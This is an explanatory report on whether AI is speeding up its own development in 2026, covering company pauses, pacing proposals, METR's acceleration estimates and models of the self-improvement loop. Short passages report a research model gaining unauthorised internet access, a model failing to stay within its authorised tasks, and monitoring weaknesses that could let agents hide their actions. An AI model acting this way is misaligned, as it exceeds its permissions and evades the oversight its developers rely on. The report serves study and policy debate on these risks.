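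Past predictions about which jobs would be hardest to automate give little guidance. *The Economist* notes that designing new algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it in 2025. People may also keep some tasks that AI could do. A company might want a person to approve each training run because someone has to answer for the result. This kind of human work would shrink only if the company chose to give it up, as the one He and colleagues studied did with much of its human review.

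### What companies stopped in 2026

David Chalmers thought unwillingness to continue was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. In 2026, AI companies paused some of their work, usually for weeks.

After a July security incident involving its AI agents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, which had also had security incidents during testing, announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

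According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter with a broader request, and OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. In it, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the workers asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to stop working in the meantime.

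On 12 September, Dario Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he worried that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei thought even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not want to halt training.

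*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements committed them to little. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding a model from the public doesn't slow a self-improvement loop if the company keeps using it for research.

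OpenAI stopped more of its work later that month, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited, unauthorised internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened security and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Shelving the release did not by itself stop OpenAI from using the model.

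The next day, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and did not stop any training.

Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety-related work and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, which would recover some of the lost time.

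### A wait in every turn of the loop

A single six-week delay makes everything after it six weeks late but doesn't change how fast the loop then runs. Anthropic also adopted a rule that could slow each turn of the loop. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. This rule has a proportionally larger effect on faster loops, adding about 8% to a generation time of six months but doubling one of two weeks.

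Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that American law include speed limits to prevent full RSI. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A laboratory could then complete at most six turns of the loop in a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. That would rule out the kind of infinity that Toby Ord analysed, but if each turn raised ability by half, six turns would still raise it more than 11-fold in a year.

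Such a rule would also be hard to define. A laboratory might improve its models in many small steps, none big enough to trigger the wait, or keep working with the previous model during the wait. Anthropic's rule exempts research on safety, alignment and security, and *Tech Trenches* points out that the company itself decides which research qualifies. A better method for making models follow instructions, for example, might make them both safer and more useful for research.

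OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this score differently, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. OpenAI did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

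### Pressure to keep going

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a substantial delay. By his account, only a few months usually separate the American companies from one another, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. OpenAI also said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026).

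Companies could avoid much of this disadvantage by slowing down together, but UA.News reports that such an agreement might count as an illegal cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A law requiring every American company to slow down would solve this legal problem. However, Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

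Rivalry between states makes an international agreement harder still. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei gave China some reason to think so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Still, the two governments have not ruled out all cooperation, and in September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

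Investors also add pressure against slowing down. Before Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, it warned investors in its filings that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its shares still rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News. But an index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the news. A longer delay would be a better test. Investors may even like slower progress if it means spending less on each new model, though Nvidia, which sells chips to the laboratories, opposes a slowdown.

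Some critics suspect that the calls for caution serve the companies' interests. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic first called for the option of a pause in June, days after it reportedly filed for its stock-market listing. That timing is compatible with either concern about safety or self-interest, and a company can sincerely want a slower race while also benefiting from rules that bind its rivals.

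Secrecy makes all of these promises hard to check. *Tech Trenches* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the new run begin. *Tech Trenches* still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Evaluators inside the companies could help, and Anthropic says they have started work. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), when METR reviewed Anthropic's progress, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the public version. The company argued that publishing the details would show others how to go faster.

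### Slowing a loop that is already fast

There are good reasons to think people could stop even a fast loop. Training a leading model takes many chips, and whoever controls the data centre can turn them off. The 2026 pauses show that companies will stop valuable work when they are alarmed enough, even if no law requires it. And if only one company had a fast loop, it would soon be so far ahead that it could stop and check its work without losing its lead.

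But faster progress would leave people less time to decide. *AI pioneers warn of an “intelligence explosion”* (Olson, 2026) describes a white paper by Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. In one of its scenarios, a year's worth of advances arrives within weeks. If that took four weeks, AI would advance by about six and a half years' worth, at the old pace, while a government spent six months passing a law. The researchers stress that an explosion is far from certain, but they want ways to pause the work in place beforehand because "the window for action may close" once it begins.

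Pausing would also set a company back further. At that speed, a six-week pause would give up a year and a half of progress at the old pace. If a rival with an equally fast loop carried on, the company could lose its lead for good. Relying on voluntary pauses is therefore risky, since companies would be under the most pressure to continue just when a pause mattered most.

People also have to notice a problem. A company that has AI do most of its checking may not notice one until another system reports it. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

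People also disagree about how long a slowdown would need to last. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe would probably take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

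Amodei faces a similar difficulty. If American companies are at most six to 12 months ahead, as he estimates, they can't slow down by more than that without letting China catch up, unless China slows down too. But he hopes to gain an extra year or two. Restrictions on chip sales might lengthen the American lead enough to allow this, but otherwise even his more modest slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

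## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Dario Amodei's case for slowing down depends on the claim that AI is already making AI research much faster. People measure this in three ways and often quote one as if it were another. The first is the share of code that AI writes. The second is researcher uplift, which is how much more one researcher gets done with AI than without it. The third is the acceleration factor, which is how much faster AI capability is improving than in an earlier reference period.

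### Code, uplift and acceleration

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to count. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But a high share of code can coincide with a low acceleration factor.

| Measure | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | AI writes 80% of the code and takes no time to do it | 80% |
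| Researcher uplift | Coding used to take 40% of a researcher's time and now takes 8% | 1/0.68, or 1.47 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | Staff and experimental compute matter equally, and the compute has not changed | √1.47, or 1.21 |
| Acceleration factor | Half of past gains came from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, which keep growing as before | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.21, or 1.11 |

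In this example AI writes four-fifths of the code, but capability improves only 11% faster. The gain shrinks at each step because coding is only part of research, research needs chips as well as people, and capability also depends on the size of training runs. Other assumptions would give a higher figure. AI's share of the code could also rise without any gain, if engineers spent all the time they saved checking the AI's code.

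The amount of code is slightly more informative than the share. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate the researcher uplift this figure implies, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. All the models gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him, and his assumption about the value of a line is doubtful. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done.

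### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the acceleration factor is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their time added up to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

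They held about 15 interviews and studied data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

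The main published calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It dated each unreleased model to the day most employees could first use it.

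*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. So Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

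The team was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year, but METR found that this growth had not sped up.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would have added about 0.8. The guess applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Rodriguez argues that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at about the time the scores began to rise faster.

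The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, though. A model released in October 2025 came out of research done over the previous months, so if better coding tools had caused the change, it should have shown up somewhat later. It is more plausible that AI has contributed steadily since then than that it caused the first rise.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. One said that people now find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which ones work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" in several of them.

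METR also looked for limits that might stop progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no significant ones. But its view of these limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. A shortage of chips or data could also take more than a year to appear.

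### How much the 1.9 depends on the method

The confidence interval makes the 1.9 look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Nearly all of them still gave a figure near 2, according to Rodriguez.

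Toby Ord objects that much of the rise may come from Anthropic's Mythos models, which came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates an acceleration factor of about 1.4.

Anthropic's data give the objection some support. The company placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier leading models, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released afterwards, was only about one point above the trend. Progress at 29 points a year instead of 15 adds 14 extra points in a year. If 5.8 of those points came from a single jump, the remaining 8.2 would mean that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.5.

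The scores of the newest unreleased models kept rising at the faster rate, which makes a jump alone less likely. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the points well. There are too few models after Mythos to distinguish this from a steady doubling, but both readings include some lasting acceleration.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal speed would look like acceleration.

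Part of the acceleration may also come from the shift to reasoning models, which companies train, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these models made a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so METR's reference period includes nearly a year of the older models, which improved more slowly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

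The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. Public data can confirm that Anthropic's scores have risen faster, but they provide much less evidence about why.

The AECI may also be a poor measure of what people care about. It concentrates on well-specified tasks, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning leading models already get most answers right. METR doesn't know whether less well-specified work has sped up as much. The AECI could instead understate the speedup. Claude's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

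### Evidence that only METR has seen

According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's roughly 100-page report includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks. Someone would need this information to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop.

The redactions also make it hard to judge the objections to the AECI calculation. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the benchmark scores were only the part of the evidence METR could publish, and that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence. METR's staff say the redacted evidence made them take the doubling more seriously, which is a reason to give their judgement more weight than the graph alone would justify. But they also say that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither they nor Anthropic's researchers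 were sure how to combine it.

Outsiders can't test the unreleased models. Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to them, and used Anthropic's scores instead of testing them itself. The result depends heavily on these models. thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate.

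METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

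Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did two weeks after the assessment appeared. A report that its models were improving twice as fast might attract investors, but it might also attract regulators, and it put pressure on the company to strengthen its security. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

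Several people who follow the subject closely changed their minds after reading the assessment. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These reactions show how unexpected the result was, but they add no new evidence, because these people had read the same redacted text as everyone else.

### Why a 12-fold uplift counts for little

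Anthropic's employees report a far larger effect than METR does. In October they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

METR had good reason to distrust such estimates. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

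That result describes the tools of early 2025 and doesn't show that AI still slows developers down. METR began a second trial later that year and published results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new participants about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI and so left out some of the work where AI helped most.

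The lasting lesson of the first trial is that people judge their own speed badly. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, developers believed they had spent 80 minutes but had really spent 119, so they overestimated their productivity by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size can't explain the whole gap at Anthropic, because dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves 8.

Much of the rest probably comes from extra work that is less valuable. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Someone who tests ten ideas instead of one may feel ten times as productive, but if the first idea was already the best, the other nine will usually add much less. The extra experiments also have to share the same supply of chips.

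So even a perfectly accurate productivity survey would not give the acceleration factor. In the invented example at the start, an uplift of 12 instead of 1.47 would make algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast and give an acceleration factor of about 2.2. This is close to METR's estimate, so an uplift of 12 is consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. The match isn't evidence that either figure is right, because different assumptions about chips and training runs would give a different acceleration factor.

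METR has also criticised Anthropic's surveys when they pointed to a smaller effect. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a staff survey as part of its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) replied that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording of the questions could affect the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

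### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own role could affect the result.

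The index is more like the share of code than the acceleration factor. Suppose the 26% is work that used to take 26% of researchers' time, and that Claude now does it instantly. By Amdahl's law, the rest of the work would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35. AI would also have to speed up much of the other 74% to double the pace of research, which fits what people told METR about AI assistance.

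The index also seems to conflict with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Both can be true if Claude mostly leads smaller or more routine projects. Leading a project under supervision is also easier than choosing a good research question, which the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do.

Anthropic has given several figures for the acceleration factor. The September system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its own higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not released.

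These figures matter because Anthropic has set itself a threshold: it is supposed to have much stronger security and monitoring in place once AI speeds up its research enough to bring two years of progress in one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed 2 overall, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator.

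The public version did not show how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The threshold is well short of full automation. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to.

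### OpenAI's tasks and the public trend

OpenAI measures its progress by what its AI systems can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

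An intern that can do several days' work could speed up research by a lot or a little, depending on how often it succeeds, how much supervision it needs, and whether its tasks were holding up the research. OpenAI has not published an acceleration factor that outsiders could compare with METR's.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best public comparison because Epoch AI applies it to models from every company. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, found growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore clearly accelerated in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but there was no second acceleration of similar size.

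The most recent scores are consistent with a little more acceleration, though how much depends on which earlier rate they are compared with. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is 1.1 times Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, and 1.4 times the rate of about 11.5 points a year between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.

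| Estimate | Acceleration factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| METR, from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's internal indicators |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's own estimate in September |
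| dprkay | 1.63 | METR's graph, with a jump at Mythos |
| Ord | About 1.4 | METR's graph, with a jump at Mythos |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | Anthropic's models alongside those of its rivals |
| Best public ECI score | 1.1 to 1.4 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, against two earlier trends |

All of these figures are above 1, but most reuse Anthropic's scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate measurements would be. The main conflict is between Anthropic's history and the public trend. One company can speed up without moving the overall frontier if it starts behind and catches up. The unreleased models may also explain some of the difference, since METR's figure includes them and the public one does not. If so, the public trend should steepen when Anthropic releases models that good, unless its rivals already have equally good ones.

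In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's data on the length of real work tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time inside the company. From June to October, this length grew far more slowly than either METR's time horizons or the *AI 2027* forecast would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to grade them, and so leave out much of what makes ordinary research messy.

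OpenAI's data are a useful correction, but they probably miss some of the improvement in AI, because employees are likely to give better models harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers the success rate. A benchmark avoids this by giving every model the same tasks, though companies can then train their models to do well on it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure.

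Slow growth on real tasks at OpenAI is evidence against assuming that a doubling on benchmarks means a doubling in all research. It doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers a different company and only well-specified tasks. Naam notes that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models have also improved twice as fast at the work its researchers give them.

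## Whether the measured speed-up is enough for an explosion

Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, that doesn't show that their progress would keep accelerating by itself. Suppose new staff and chips bring one unit of progress a year, and AI turns every gain into half as much further gain. The first unit then leads to half a unit, the half to a quarter, and so on, adding up to two units. The company progresses twice as fast as it would without AI's help, but its pace then stays the same. If it stops adding staff and chips, progress slows.

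The strength of the loop, *p*, is the fraction of each gain that comes back as further gain. If staff and chips grow steadily, Cunningham and colleagues' equations imply that AI eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *p*).

| Strength of the loop, *p* | Eventual pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
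| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

Acceleration sustains itself only if the feedback loop has a strength above 1. A company with such a loop would also double its pace at some point, so a doubling could occur with or without an explosion.

### The September calibration

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the self-improvement loop by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research, how much research effort increases with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and how much the ECI rises as algorithms improve.

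They put the returns to research, *r*, at about 1. To estimate how the ECI responds to better algorithms, they compared the scores of models trained with different amounts of compute, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. The score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or 4.5 points for each doubling.

With those two numbers, the loop passes the threshold if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. In their example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

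To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from AI at about fourfold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point.

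One turn of the loop then works like this:

1. Researchers double algorithmic efficiency, which raises the ECI score by 4.5 points.
2. At 9% per point, the better AI raises research effort by 48%.
3. With *r* at 1, the extra effort eventually makes the algorithms another 48% more efficient.

A gain of 48% is slightly less than 0.6 of a doubling, so the loop's strength is about 0.6. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have needed to multiply research effort nearly 12-fold.

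### How firm the three numbers are

Two of the paper's authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR. In a July note on an earlier version of the paper (METR, 2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

The returns to research, *r*, could alone change the answer. Published estimates of algorithmic progress imply an *r* anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1, which would put the strength of the loop between 0.2 and 1.2. The fastest of those estimates would mean that the loop has already passed the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues had no data on what laboratories spend on compute to run AI for research, so their figure for research effort leaves out this fast-growing input. Including it could put *r* below 1.

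They consider the 6.5 the best-measured of the three numbers. It is still uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms bring large gains only when developers also use more chips. If doubling efficiency on fixed chips raised the score only half as much as doubling compute, the strength of the loop would fall from about 0.6 to 0.3.

The 9% figure is the least reliable. It relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The fourfold figure also covers only human work, but research also needs chips. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, multiplying it by four raises total effort only 1.6-fold, and the strength of the loop is about 0.2.

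The best argument that the loop is stronger than 0.6 is that 9% is an average over 16 points. If the gain per point had risen steadily from 2% to 16%, the average would still be 9%, but the newest model would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

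The calculation also leaves out other feedback loops, such as revenue that pays for chips. In another, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems, which can look for still better algorithms. This second loop could push the total above 1 even if the main loop fell short.

That extra loop seems weak at present. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and the returns on that spending diminished much more slowly.

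### What METR's doubling adds

METR published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks after the September version of the calibration, and Cunningham and colleagues do not seem to have released a revision that uses it. Their equations still give a rough idea of what the assessment implies. If AI had caused the whole doubling, and the pace had settled, the strength of the loop would be 0.5. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so without AI the pace would be 1.2 times its earlier level instead of 2 times, which gives a strength of 0.4.

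That result is less reassuring than it looks. The formula assumes that the pace has stopped rising, so it cannot give a strength above 1, however fast progress becomes. The calculation also leaves out some help from AI during METR's reference period.

Later models will provide a better test. If the loop has a strength of about 0.5, Anthropic's models should keep gaining about 29 points a year. If the strength is above 1, the yearly gain should keep rising even if staff and chips grow no faster than before. METR had only one year of faster progress to study, which is too little to tell these two cases apart. In the conclusions that thezvi quotes, METR warns of a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because it saw no strong diminishing returns.

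The productivity polls at Anthropic don't show that the loop has passed the threshold either. With *r* at 1, research effort would have to double with every 4.5-point gain, or about every eight weeks at 29 points a year. Staff reported that their uplift had doubled, from about 6 to 12, but this took a few months. So even these generous figures probably fall short of the required rate, if Anthropic's index has roughly the same scale as Epoch's.

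### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

In a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam wrote that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling in strength would be enough.

Their paper also describes a method that uses laboratories' spending on running AI for research, rather than surveys, to estimate the gain in research effort. This method can produce a result like Naam's. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly and 10% of its research spending is on running AI systems, then 1% more AI labour should add about 0.1% to research effort. Epoch AI's figures from 2023 suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. Each point would therefore raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%,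 and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an explosion.

The 10% is an assumption, and Naam may have used different inputs. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on how one estimates the gain in research effort.

| Basis for the estimate | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, applied to all research effort | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
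| Fourfold uplift, applied to labour as a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Uplift of 1.4 to 2 times, from a METR survey of technical workers | 2.1% to 4.3% | 0.14 to 0.28 | 3.6 to 7.3 |
| AI labour at 10% of research spending | 1.5% to 3% | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 |
| AI labour at 50% of research spending | 7.5% to 15% | 0.49 to 0.98 | 1 to 2 |

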